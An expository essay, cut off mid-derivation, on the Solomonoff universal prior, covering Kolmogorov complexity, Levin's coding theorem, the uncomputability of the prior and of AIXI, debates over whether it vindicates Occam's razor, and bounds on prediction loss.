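# What the Solomonoff Prior Favours: Short Programs, Simple Worlds and the Agents That Rely on Them

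## What is a universal prior?

A universal prior is a rule that gives a starting probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, with higher probabilities for hypotheses that have shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by starting from these probabilities and updating them on each new observation.

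The universal prior belongs to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it. Philosophers know it as a proposed solution to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. In agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, the prior supplies the beliefs of AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

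### Why prediction needs a prior

A Bayesian forecaster assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list. When data arrive, the forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they sum to one. This procedure, called Bayes' rule, does not specify the starting probabilities. The data cannot determine them either, because the forecaster needs starting probabilities before using any data.

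Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give an example with ravens in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Suppose a million ravens exist and an observer has seen a thousand of them, all black. If the observer began by treating every possible number of black ravens as equally likely, the probability that all million are black is now 1,001 in 1,000,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A second observer, who began by putting half of the probability on "all ravens are black" and spreading the other half evenly over every possible number, would now be about 99.9 per cent sure. Both have updated correctly on the same thousand birds. To use the ravens to choose between their initial probabilities, they would need a further prior over those initial probabilities.

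If there are infinitely many hypotheses, giving them all the same probability means giving each one zero. Even when the list is finite, equal probabilities aren't neutral, because they depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, a thousand draws from an urn of black and white balls can produce 1,001 different counts of black balls. If every count is equally likely, each has a probability of 1/1001. If every sequence of draws is equally likely instead, the probability of exactly 500 black balls is about 1/40, because an enormous number of sequences contain 500 black balls, and the probability of all black is $2^{-1000}$.

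Many Bayesians accept this. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes an establishment view on which rationality requires coherent probabilities and correct updating, and the prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. Solomonoff's proposal breaks with that view by taking the list of hypotheses from the theory of computation and their weights from the lengths of programs.

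### Programs, machines and complexity

In this literature, a program is a string of bits on the input tape of a Turing machine, the abstract computer with unlimited memory that Alan Turing described in 1936.

A monotone machine reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, and it can never erase what it has written. More input can therefore only lengthen the output, which makes the machine suitable for predicting a sequence that may go on forever. A prefix machine prints one finite object and halts. Its programs are self-delimiting, meaning the machine can detect where a program ends without an end marker, so no valid program is the beginning of another.

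A universal machine can run every program of every other machine of its kind. Each machine $T_i$ has a fixed code word $I(i)$, and when the universal machine $U$ receives $I(i)$ followed by a program $p$, it prints whatever $T_i$ would print on $p$. Everything below assumes that one such $U$ has been chosen as the reference machine, and the numbers depend on that choice.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes the reference machine output x. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a row of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the first, but typically no program for the second is much shorter than one that contains all the digits. The complexity of a hypothesis, expressed as a probability assignment, is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it. Because no self-delimiting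 program is the beginning of another, the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all such programs is at most one (Kraft's inequality). This bound allows $2^{-\text{length}}$ to serve as a program's probability.

### The coin-flip definition

Imagine that someone writes the input tape of a universal monotone machine by flipping a fair coin, one flip per bit. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, so

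$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of p, the star stands for any continuation (including none), and the sum runs over minimal programs. A program is minimal for x if cutting any bits off its end would stop it from printing x. Without that restriction the sum would count the same program over and over, since a program that has already printed x still prints x when someone adds junk to the end.

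Rathmanner and Hutter derive the weighting by length from indifference, though it can look like a preference put in by hand. They fix a large length L and treat all $2^L$ inputs of that length as equally likely. A program of n bits can be padded out to length L in $2^{L-n}$ ways, so its share of the inputs is $2^{L-n} \times 2^{-L} = 2^{-n}$. Each extra bit halves the share. Levin's coding theorem makes the special role of the shortest program precise for finite objects. The indifference is between inputs to a chosen machine, so someone who distrusts the choice of machine will not find it neutral.

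We predict the next bit using the ordinary rule for conditional probability. Given x, the probability that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x), where xb is x followed by b.

M is a semimeasure, a function that gives the empty string at most one and lets the continuations of any string sum to less than the string itself. Under a true probability measure, the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to the probability of x, because something must come next. Under M they add up to less, since some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Solomonoff also described a normalised version, which rescales the probabilities at every step to remove the loss. Some writers have tried to read the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that a framework meant to encode every prediction problem in bits could encode the end of the world in bits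 too, and regards the semimeasure as mainly a formal necessity.

### A toy machine with four programs

We can illustrate the arithmetic with a machine that has only four working programs, all of which begin with 1. If an input begins with 0, the machine loops forever without producing any output.

| Program | Length | Output | Prior weight | Weight after 0, 1, 0 | Fourth bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
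| A: 11 | 2 | 000000… | 1/4 | 0 | – |
| B: 101 | 3 | 010101… | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| C: 1001 | 4 | 010010… | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| D: 1000 | 4 | 010, then nothing | 1/16 | 1/16 | none |

The prior weights of the four programs add up to 1/2, and the other half belongs to inputs that print nothing. If the first three observed bits are 0, 1, 0, the second bit rules out program A, which started with half of the programs' combined weight. Programs B, C and D all fit the three bits, and their combined weight of 1/4 is the toy value of M(010).

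Only B outputs a 1 as the fourth bit, and only C outputs a 0. The probability of a 1 is (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2, and that of a 0 is (1/16)/(1/4) = 1/4. The remaining 1/4 belongs to D, which outputs nothing more, and is an example of the semimeasure gap. Normalising removes the gap and gives 2/3 for a 1 and 1/3 for a 0.

B had twice the weight of C before any data, and it still does after three bits, though a fourth bit could separate them. As long as two deterministic programs agree with everything seen so far, the evidence cannot change the ratio of their weights, which depends only on the difference in their lengths.

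The toy machine is not universal. It gives probability zero to every string that begins with 1, and it cannot simulate any other machine. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, including at least one for every computable sequence, so M gives each of these sequences a positive probability.

### The same prior as a weighted mixture

There is a second way to build a universal prior, which looks quite different at first. Instead of flipping coins, list the hypotheses and average over them. The hypotheses are all the lower-semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower-semicomputable" (or "enumerable") means that a computer can produce a rising series of estimates that approaches the true value from below. The universal mixture is then

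$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(x)$$

where $\nu$ ranges over the hypotheses, every weight $w_\nu$ is positive, the weights sum to at most one, and a computer can approximate the weights from below as well. The usual choice of weight is $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

The hypotheses in this list can be random processes, even though the programs in the coin-flip definition are deterministic, because a program can use part of its input as a source of chance. For example, one machine simply copies its input to its output. After the code word that selects this machine, the remaining coin flips appear directly as output, so the machine represents the hypothesis that the data are fair coin flips. The weight of the code word is this hypothesis's weight in the sum, and every string of n bits gets $2^{-n}$ times that weight.

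Earlier work had shown that the two constructions agree up to multiplicative constants. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that they define the same class of functions, if one ignores the value at the empty string. Every coin-flip prior is a universal mixture, and every universal mixture is the coin-flip prior of some universal machine. The proof of the first claim only regroups the sum. Each working program of U consists of a code word $I(i)$ and a program for machine $T_i$, so the sum splits into one part per machine, with weight $2^{-\ell(I(i))}$. The proof of the second claim starts from the mixture's weights, breaks each into powers of two, and builds a machine whose code words have the matching lengths.

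So choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing a set of weights. Sterkenburg reports that the same class of priors results when the input comes from another computable source instead of a fair coin, so long as the source gives no single infinite sequence positive probability and the machines suit the source. In that representation, the simple link between weight and program length disappears. This is one reason Sterkenburg is wary of attributing these priors' success to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

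The property that does the work in the proofs is dominance. For every lower-semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$ there is a positive constant c, the same for all strings, such that

$$M(x) \geq c \cdot \nu(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

For a mixture, this follows directly because $w_\nu \nu(x)$ is one of the terms of the sum and the other terms cannot be negative. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) gives the constant as $2^{-K(\nu)}$, up to a factor that does not depend on $\nu$. If the true process has a complexity of 100 bits, M may assign the data a probability $2^{100}$ times smaller than would a forecaster who knew the process from the start. The gap cannot get much larger than that, however long the data grow, and the standard bounds on prediction errors depend on this limit.

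Wood and colleagues show that a semimeasure can dominate everything on the list without being a universal mixture. A universal prior always loses some probability at each step, because for any program that prints x and continues, there is a slightly longer one that prints x and stops. But we can alter a dominating semimeasure so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly one half each, and no probability is lost at that step. The altered semimeasure still dominates, but no universal machine produces it. Since convergence needs only dominance, Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra properties of the narrower class improve prediction.

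The universal prior was Solomonoff's idea, and Leonid Levin made much of it rigorous. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) set out four models of induction, one of which derives prior probabilities from the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine. He warned in the abstract that "Few rigorous results are presented." Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the framework of semimeasures, first in a 1970 article with Alexander Zvonkin. Levin (1971) then proved that a universal semicomputable measure exists in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*.

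The dissertation also calculates that, under M, a run of n zeros followed by a 1 typically has a probability of around 1/n, give or take logarithmic factors. Levin cautions that this result does not mean the chance of no sunrise tomorrow is about one in 3,650,000 after ten thousand years of sunrises, because people know other things about the Sun.

### Why no computer can calculate it

A computer can approximate M(x) from below. At stage t it runs every program of up to t bits for t steps and adds up the weights of the minimal programs whose output begins with x. The estimate never falls, and in the limit it reaches M(x). But the computer cannot determine how far the estimate is below M(x), because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x, and no general procedure can determine which programs will.

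Predictions are even harder to compute, because a prediction is a ratio, M(xb)/M(x), and as the estimates of both numbers rise, the ratio can move either way. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that these conditional probabilities are limit-computable but belong to no lower class. A program can output guesses that converge to the right value, but there is no guaranteed bound in either direction at any stage.

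This is unavoidable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the underlying argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor, given the bits so far, assigns a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and pick each bit. But the predictor does not converge to the truth on it, because it never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. So no computable predictor converges to the truth on every computable sequence.

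Putnam's recipe defeats Laplace's rule of succession, for example. After n observations, k of them ones, the rule gives the next bit a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) of being 1. If the recipe breaks ties in favour of 0, it produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Although this pattern is obvious, the rule never gives the bit that actually comes next a probability above 1/2.

The same argument explains the use of semimeasures. A mixture over only the computable probability measures would dominate all of them, but it could not itself be computable, or Putnam's recipe would defeat it. Similarly, in computability theory, the partial functions, where a program may fail to halt, have a universal member, but the functions that a program computes for every input do not. Semimeasures, whose programs may stop producing output, are the probabilistic counterpart of partial functions. Hutter compared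 seven classes of measures and semimeasures, sorted by how computable they are, and only the lower-semicomputable semimeasures have a member that dominates the entire class.

Sterkenburg thinks that this gains less than it seems to. M belongs to its own class, but its predictions are not computable to the same degree. Anyone who wants a forecast must stop the approximation at some point and use the current number. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it, but if no computable rule decides, the prior was never usable in practice. If one gives up on computability altogether, it is unclear why one should not prefer a simpler mixture, made up of computable measures, which unlike M gives genuine probabilities.

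These seem to be good objections to using M for prediction, but they are much weaker objections to studying it, because we can prove a great deal about which strings have large values of M without being able to compute any of those values exactly.

### From sequences to environments

The predictor described so far only observes a sequence. An agent also acts, and its actions may affect what it observes next. To cover this case, Hutter replaced programs that print a sequence with environment programs, which take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. What an environment program returns at each step must not depend on the agent's later actions.

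AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior over environment programs. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its decision rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The agent runs for m cycles, and k is the current one. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward r.

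The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here q is an environment program, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and U is the universal machine that runs it on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The last sum adds the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that, given those actions, return exactly the listed observations and rewards. Those observations and rewards include the agent's real past, so any program that got the past wrong drops out, as program A did in the toy example. The square bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.

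The operators on the left represent the agent's planning, and they alternate because actions and observations alternate in time. Each $\sum$ adds up over the observations and rewards that might come next, and each max represents the agent choosing the best action given what it has seen by then. The "arg max" selects the action with the highest score. The formula does not divide by the total weight of the surviving programs, because doing so would scale every action's score by the same factor.

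Suppose it is the last cycle and only two environment programs remain. One is 2 bits long and gives a reward of 0.3 for going left and nothing for going right. The other is 3 bits long and gives 0.9 for going right and nothing for going left. Left scores 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.075, and right scores 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.1125. The agent goes right, although the program that rewards this has half the weight of the other.

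Leike and Hutter give the equivalent definition in mixture form. The hypotheses are now lower-semicomputable semimeasures over observations and rewards, conditional on actions, and AIXI is the policy that does best in their weighted sum. Actions are only inputs, so the mixture does not assign probabilities to what the agent will do. The environment program outputs both observations and rewards, so the prior favours simple reward functions as well as simple dynamics. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes this explicit in its account of AIXI.

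AIXI is uncomputable because it relies on M, and it is even harder to compute than M. Hutter described the agent's actions as limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter later showed that they are not when AIXI has its standard form and an unlimited lifetime. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite stage of approximation can distinguish a tie from a very small difference. The other is that the usual definition of long-run value conditions on the agent surviving forever. Leike and Hutter avoid both obstacles, and get a limit-computable version, by defining value recursively and letting the agent choose any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

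## Why do short programs carry so much weight?

The phrase "simple programs dominate the universal prior" can mean three things. It can mean that each extra bit halves a program's weight, which follows from the coin flips. It can mean that the shortest program for an output contributes a fixed share of that output's total probability, which Levin proved for finite objects. It can also mean that long programs hardly matter even when combined, which is false.

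### One more bit, half the weight

A program of n bits has a weight of $2^{-n}$, so a program 20 bits longer than another has about a millionth of its weight. Adding 100 bytes of code divides the weight by $2^{800}$, or about $10^{241}$.

Halving a program's weight for each extra bit does not by itself give short programs most of the weight, because each extra bit also doubles the number of possible strings. If every string were a program, the strings of each length would have a total weight of one, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

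Self-delimiting programs avoid this problem because their total weight is at most one, a result known as Kraft's inequality. To see why, we can assign each program the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. The program 101, for example, gets the numbers from 5/8 up to 6/8. A program of n bits gets an interval of length $2^{-n}$, which is also its weight. Two intervals can overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which never happens with self-delimiting programs. Since the intervals all fit between 0 and 1 without overlapping, their lengths add up to at most one.

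*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) also proves the converse. Given any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, we can find self-delimiting code words with exactly those lengths. We sort the lengths from short to long, cut the matching intervals from the line in that order, starting at the left end, and use their addresses as the code words. For example, the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 give the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111.

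The inequality caps the total, but it leaves open how the total divides among outputs, or among program lengths.

### Many long programs imply a short one

Let m(x) be the probability that a universal prefix machine, fed coin flips, prints the finite object x and halts. M is the corresponding probability for the beginnings of sequences. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits and contributes $2^{-K(x)}$, so m(x) is at least that large. It could be much larger if x had many other programs.

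The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) give the example of a 50-bit string x with three shortest programs, each of length K(x), and four programs that are one bit longer. The three contribute $3 \times 2^{-K(x)}$ and the four contribute another $2 \times 2^{-K(x)}$, so together the seven have five times the weight of one shortest program. One might expect this factor to keep growing for longer strings, since some might have a million shortest programs and others a billion.

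Levin's coding theorem excludes this. There is a constant C, the same for every x, such that

$$2^{-K(x)} \leq m(x) \leq C \cdot 2^{-K(x)}.$$

Equivalently, $K(x) = -\log_2 m(x)$ up to a fixed number of bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin reached the result independently.

Gács proves the theorem by turning probability into a code, and we can sketch the construction in a few steps. Run all programs in parallel and keep a running total, for each x, of the weights of the programs that have printed x and halted. These totals rise towards m(x). Whenever the total for x passes a new power of two, $2^{-k}$, cut a fresh piece of length $2^{-k-1}$ from the unit interval, moving from left to right, and label it x. (If a total jumps past several powers at once, only the largest counts.)

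The pieces cut for x have lengths of at most a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of m(x), so they add up to no more than m(x). The values of m(x) add up to at most one, so all the pieces fit in an interval of length one. The largest power of two below m(x) is at least m(x)/2, so the last piece for x has a length of at least m(x)/4. That piece must contain an interval that belongs to a single binary string and is at least a quarter as long as the piece. The string therefore has at most $-\log_2 m(x) + 4$ bits.

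The string now works as a program for x on a new machine, which repeats the construction, finds the piece that contains the string's interval, and prints that piece's label. Since the universal machine can simulate the new machine after reading a fixed code word, K(x) exceeds $-\log_2 m(x)$ by at most four bits plus the length of that code word.

So an output cannot be probable merely because many complicated programs print it. The key step, stated in *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026), is that if k programs of length n print x, then some program of about $n - \log_2 k$ bits prints it too. If a million 100-bit programs print x, then so does one of about 80 bits, plus a constant. Gács shows something similar for outputs of random processes. If a computable distribution $\mu$ gives x the probability $\mu(x)$, then K(x) is at most $-\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu)$, plus a constant. An outcome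 with a one-in-a-million chance under a process that takes 100 bits to describe therefore has a program of about 120 bits.

The theorem also limits the number of programs that come close to the shortest. Suppose N programs for x are at most c bits longer than the shortest one. Each has a weight of at least $2^{-K(x)-c}$, and their sum cannot exceed $C \cdot 2^{-K(x)}$. Therefore

$$N \leq C \cdot 2^{c}.$$

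With c = 0, this means that no object, however large, has more than C shortest programs.

Many programs slightly longer than the minimum are just the shortest program with dead code attached. For example, we can add an instruction to read some further bits and ignore them. Those bits can be anything, but the program has to specify how many there are so that the machine stops in the right place. If the whole addition takes c bits, specifying the number of ignored bits uses about K(c) of them, which leaves about $2^{c-K(c)}$ ways to fill in the rest. More generally, Gács shows that about $2^{n-K(x,n)}$ programs of length n print x, where K(x,n) is the complexity of the pair (x,n).

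The shortest program for x has at least 1/C of the total weight of x, but C depends on the machine and may be enormous. If the code word in the proof has 100 bits, the proof guarantees a share of only $2^{-104}$. The theorem is informative because the same C applies to every x, however complex. It does not show that one program has most of the weight for any particular x.

### The long programs taken together

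The coding theorem compares programs with the same output. If we ignore outputs and sort all programs by length, the picture is quite different. Gács proves that, on a universal prefix machine, about $2^{n-K(n)}$ of the $2^n$ strings of length n are halting programs. Here K(n) is the complexity of the number n. Each program weighs $2^{-n}$, so

$$\text{total weight of the programs of length } n \;\approx\; 2^{-K(n)},$$

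up to a constant factor.

There are at least this many because a program can start with the shortest code for n and then tell the machine to copy the remaining bits to the output. The machine can calculate how many bits remain, so those bits can have any values. The code for n takes K(n) bits and the copy instruction takes a fixed number, which leaves about n − K(n) free bits.

The halting programs of length n have a total weight of at most about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, which limits how many of them there can be. To see why, suppose we feed the universal machine coin flips and, if it halts, write down the length of the program it has read. This procedure outputs n with probability equal to the total weight of all halting programs of length n. The universal machine can simulate the procedure, so this probability is at most a constant times m(n), the probability that the universal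 machine itself outputs n when fed coin flips. By the coding theorem, m(n) is about $2^{-K(n)}$.

K(n) is tiny compared with n. It is at most about $2\log_2 n$, and far smaller for lengths that are easy to describe. Describing $n = 2^k$ only requires describing k, so the programs of this length have a total weight of at least a constant divided by $k^2$. This lower bound is the constant divided by 400 for programs of $2^{20}$ bits (about a million), and the same constant divided by 1,600 for programs of $2^{40}$ bits (about a trillion). The bound falls by a factor of four between these lengths, while the weight of an individual program falls by a factor of about $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Most lengths near a million are harder to describe, and the programs of each such length have a total weight below a millionth of a different constant.

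These figures depend on using a suitable machine. Gács describes a machine that adds one or two bits to programs so that all of them have an even length. Every object's complexity rises by at most two bits, so the machine is still optimal as a measure of complexity, but its programs of odd length have no weight. It fails the stricter condition for a universal machine, which must be able to simulate any other machine when a fixed code word is placed before that machine's program.

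The tail, which is the total weight of all programs of length n or more, shrinks towards zero because the whole sum is finite, but more slowly than any computable function that decreases to zero. To prove this, let f be such a function, and let $n_j$ be the first length at which f is at most $2^{-j}$. A computer can find $n_j$ from j, so describing $n_j$ takes at most a constant number of bits more than describing j, which takes at most about $2\log_2 j$ bits. By the counting result, the programs of length $n_j$ therefore have a total weight of at least a constant divided by $j^2$, which is larger than $2^{-j}$ when j is large.

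For any length n with $n_j \le n < n_{j+1}$, f(n) is at most $2^{-j}$. The tail at n includes all the programs of length $n_{j+1}$, whose total weight is at least a constant divided by $(j+1)^2$. As j grows, $2^{-j}$ falls faster than $1/(j+1)^2$, so the ratio of the tail to f(n) grows without limit.

Simple programs dominate in the sense that, for any small fraction, such as one in a thousand, all programs beyond some length together have less than that fraction of the weight. But as the fraction gets smaller, that length grows faster than any computable function, so no algorithm can find a long enough cutoff for every fraction.

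Long programs produce complex objects as well as wastefully repeating simple outputs. Gács also counts the objects whose complexity is close to n, averaging over a few neighbouring lengths, and finds about $2^{n-K(n)}$ of them, which is roughly the number of programs of length n. Each of these objects has a probability of about $2^{-n}$, so together they have about as much weight as all the programs of that length. Although each particular complex object is improbable, a random draw from the prior therefore produces complex objects more often than the weight of any one of them would suggest.

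### Why sequences are less tidy

The discussion since Kraft's inequality has concerned programs that print an object and halt. The predictor uses M, which also counts programs that continue after printing x. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, follows common usage when he writes that the shortest programs dominate the sum and that M(x) is therefore roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, but this approximation is quite loose.

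A string x of n zeros shows how far apart M(x) and $2^{-K(x)}$ can be. A short program that prints zeros forever contributes the same weight to M(x) for every n, so M(x) never falls below that weight. A program that prints exactly n zeros and halts must also encode n, so K(x) is about K(n). For most lengths near a million, $2^{-K(x)}$ is below a millionth, up to a constant factor, while M(x) has hardly changed. Gács proves that for any string x of length n, K(x) exceeds $-\log_2 M(x)$ by at most K(n) bits, plus a constant, so the gap for a string of zeros is about as large as it can be for most lengths.

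We could try to make M(x) match the weight of the shortest program for x by no longer requiring that program to halt. Let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program on the monotone machine whose output begins with x. A program that prints zeros forever now qualifies as a program for every run of zeros. Since M(x) includes the weight of the shortest program for x, it is at least $2^{-Km(x)}$. Levin conjectured that M(x) and $2^{-Km(x)}$ agree up to a constant factor, as the corresponding quantities do for finite objects.

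*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) presents the earlier proof as a problem of allocating computer memory, in which objects request blocks of a half, a quarter or an eighth of the space and never free them. Gács disproved the conjecture in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983) with a game that is also about memory. A player called User keeps asking for more space for various items, and a player called Server allocates it permanently. Server also has to keep part of each item's space in one piece, because only a large unbroken piece has a short address.

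For finite objects, Server can allocate space to each item separately. For sequences, the space for 01 has to include the space for 010 and 011, and Server cannot know which continuation User will ask for next, so a string's space can end up in scattered fragments. The total size of these fragments corresponds to M(x), and the size of the largest corresponds to the weight of the shortest program. A string can therefore have a high probability without a correspondingly short program.

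Km(x) can exceed $-\log_2 M(x)$, but the gap is small. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* bounds it by the number of bits needed to describe $-\log_2 M(x)$, plus a constant. If M(x) is $2^{-1000}$, for example, the shortest program has at most about 1,020 bits plus the constant. Gács had shown that for binary strings the gap infinitely often exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function of the length, which grows extremely slowly. Day (2009) improved this lower bound to a function of the order of log log of the length. With an infinite alphabet, the gap can grow logarithmically, according to *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

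These gaps occur on exceptional strings. Levin also proved that if a computable random process generates a sequence, with probability one the gap stays below some constant along the whole sequence, though the constant depends on the sequence. For most purposes, it does little harm to treat M(x) as the weight of the shortest program that prints x and continues.

Constant factors matter for prediction because the probability of the next bit is the ratio M(xb)/M(x). If we know each number only to within a factor of four, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of sixteen, which is far more than the difference between a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance. Hutter warns for this reason that M and $2^{-K(x)}$ need not predict equally well. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* shows that a predictor that keeps only the shortest program, using Km in place of M, can fail with positive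 probability. Programs that contribute little to M(x) can still matter to the forecast, because they may output different next bits.

### Would any prior do the same?

Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must have some preference for short descriptions. If the weights add up to at most one, no more than 99 hypotheses can each have a weight above one per cent, and no more than 999 can each have a weight above a tenth of a per cent. The weights must therefore approach zero, whatever order the hypotheses are listed in.

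A prior can rank any finite set of hypotheses in any order, but it cannot keep giving more weight to longer hypotheses indefinitely. For example, it can give one 1,000-bit hypothesis a hundred times the weight of each 10-bit hypothesis. But only finitely many hypotheses can have at least as much weight as that one, so every hypothesis beyond some length must have less.

This is a much weaker preference than halving the weight for each bit. It doesn't determine where the weights start to fall, how fast they fall, or which language we should use to measure length. Sterkenburg points out that any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which probable things have short descriptions, so anyone's favourite hypotheses are "simple" in some code. Anyone who praises a prior for preferring simplicity therefore has to explain why its code is the right one.

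The universal prior's one distinctive virtue is that its predictions converge on every computable process. Sterkenburg's main objection is that the proof of this uses only dominance. If we exchange the weights of a 10-bit hypothesis and a 1,000-bit hypothesis in the universal mixture, both weights remain positive, the mixture still dominates every hypothesis in it, and the proof still holds. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that Occam's razor helps explain why the method works, and had made a similar point in 2016. On this view, the substantive assumption is that some computable process generates the data, and the preference for short programs is one of many ways to write the prior down.

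Convergence does not vindicate Occam's razor, but simplicity may be more than a feature of the notation. Suppose we build a universal mixture with different weights, such as ones that favour long programs. Its list of hypotheses contains every lower-semicomputable semimeasure, so it includes the original mixture, with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, at some positive weight $w$. The new mixture must therefore give each hypothesis $\nu$ an effective weight of at least $w \cdot 2^{-K(\nu)}$. The same lower bound, with a possibly different constant $w$, holds for every prior that dominates the whole list.

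A defender of Sterkenburg's view could answer that, for any finite set of hypotheses, w can be small enough that the floor has no noticeable effect on their relative weights. I think both points stand. Dominance forces a long-run preference for short programs across all hypotheses, but it barely constrains the weights of the particular hypotheses that someone might want to compare.

### Short programs as accessible predictors

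Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend the preference for short programs on other grounds. They agree that simplicity depends on the language, and that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity in some language. They ask which rival predictors a forecaster should worry about losing to, rather than looking for an absolute notion of simplicity.

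No forecaster can do well against every mathematically possible predictor, because one of them has next year's sporting results written into its code. But nobody can obtain that predictor before the results exist, except by luck. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a forecaster need only do nearly as well as the accessible predictors, meaning those that someone in its position could find and use.

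They illustrate this with a function on the numbers 0 to 18. An observer learns that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess its value at 0. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. One is the identity, $f(x) = x$, which gives 0. Another is

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19},$$

which fits equally well and gives 9. Someone could easily have chosen the identity after seeing only the first example. To single out the second function, one would need information equivalent to all three examples, and before seeing them there is no accessible way to get it.

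Ebtekar and colleagues measure how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person at a computer with internet access can retrieve it with a one-line command. In that setting, both the play and any predictor that needs it are accessible. They write that short programs are exactly the predictors that one can obtain "with substantial probability by typing at random".

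Ebtekar and colleagues argue that short programs also cover the long programs people write all the time. They are answering the objection that people write these by searching, sampling from biased sources and reusing what others have written, rather than by typing at random. If a search finds the long program, a short program can describe the search, and if the long program already exists somewhere, a short command can fetch it. To make this precise, they give the reference machine access to all the information the forecaster already has.

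This reply gives the length-based weights a purpose that the convergence proof does not. The 10-bit hypothesis deserves more weight than the 1,000-bit one because a rival is more likely to be using it, and a forecaster who swapped the two weights would risk losing much more to that rival. The two sides disagree about what a justification should show. Sterkenburg asks whether the theory shows that simple hypotheses are a better guide to the truth, and the argument from accessibility does not show this. If a process with a very long program generates the data, the universal predictor may do badly for a long time, and it can be defended on the ground that no accessible rival would have done much better. On this reading, a high prior weight for simple worlds is not evidence that the actual world is simple.

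Accessibility in this sense also doesn't depend on running time. A 50-bit program counts as highly accessible even if it needs longer than the age of the universe to make its first prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this because they want to model a predictor with unlimited computation, and they suggest time-limited versions of accessibility for future work.

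## How fast does evidence override the prior?

However long the program of the process that generates the data, its length limits how badly a universal predictor can do in total.

Evidence multiplies the relative weight of two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. A 10-bit hypothesis starts with $2^{90}$ times the weight of a 100-bit one. If the longer hypothesis correctly predicts every bit with certainty, while the shorter one treats each bit as a fair coin flip, then each bit doubles the longer one's relative weight, and the two have equal weight after 90 bits. If the data instead come from a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, and the longer hypothesis assigns exactly that probability, reaching equal weight takes about 312,000 flips.

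### The total extra loss

We can measure a forecaster's errors by log loss. A forecaster who gave probability $p$ to the bit that came next loses $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, about 0.15 bits for 90 per cent, and about 6.6 bits for 1 per cent.

The probabilities that M gives to the successive bits of a string x multiply to M(x), so its total loss on x is $-\log_2 M(x)$. Likewise, a hypothesis $\nu$ has a total loss of $-\log_2 \nu(x)$. By dominance, M(x) is at least $w \cdot \nu(x)$, where w is the weight of $\nu$. Therefore

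$$-\log_2 M(x) - \left(-\log_2 \nu(x)\right) \leq -\log_2 w.$$

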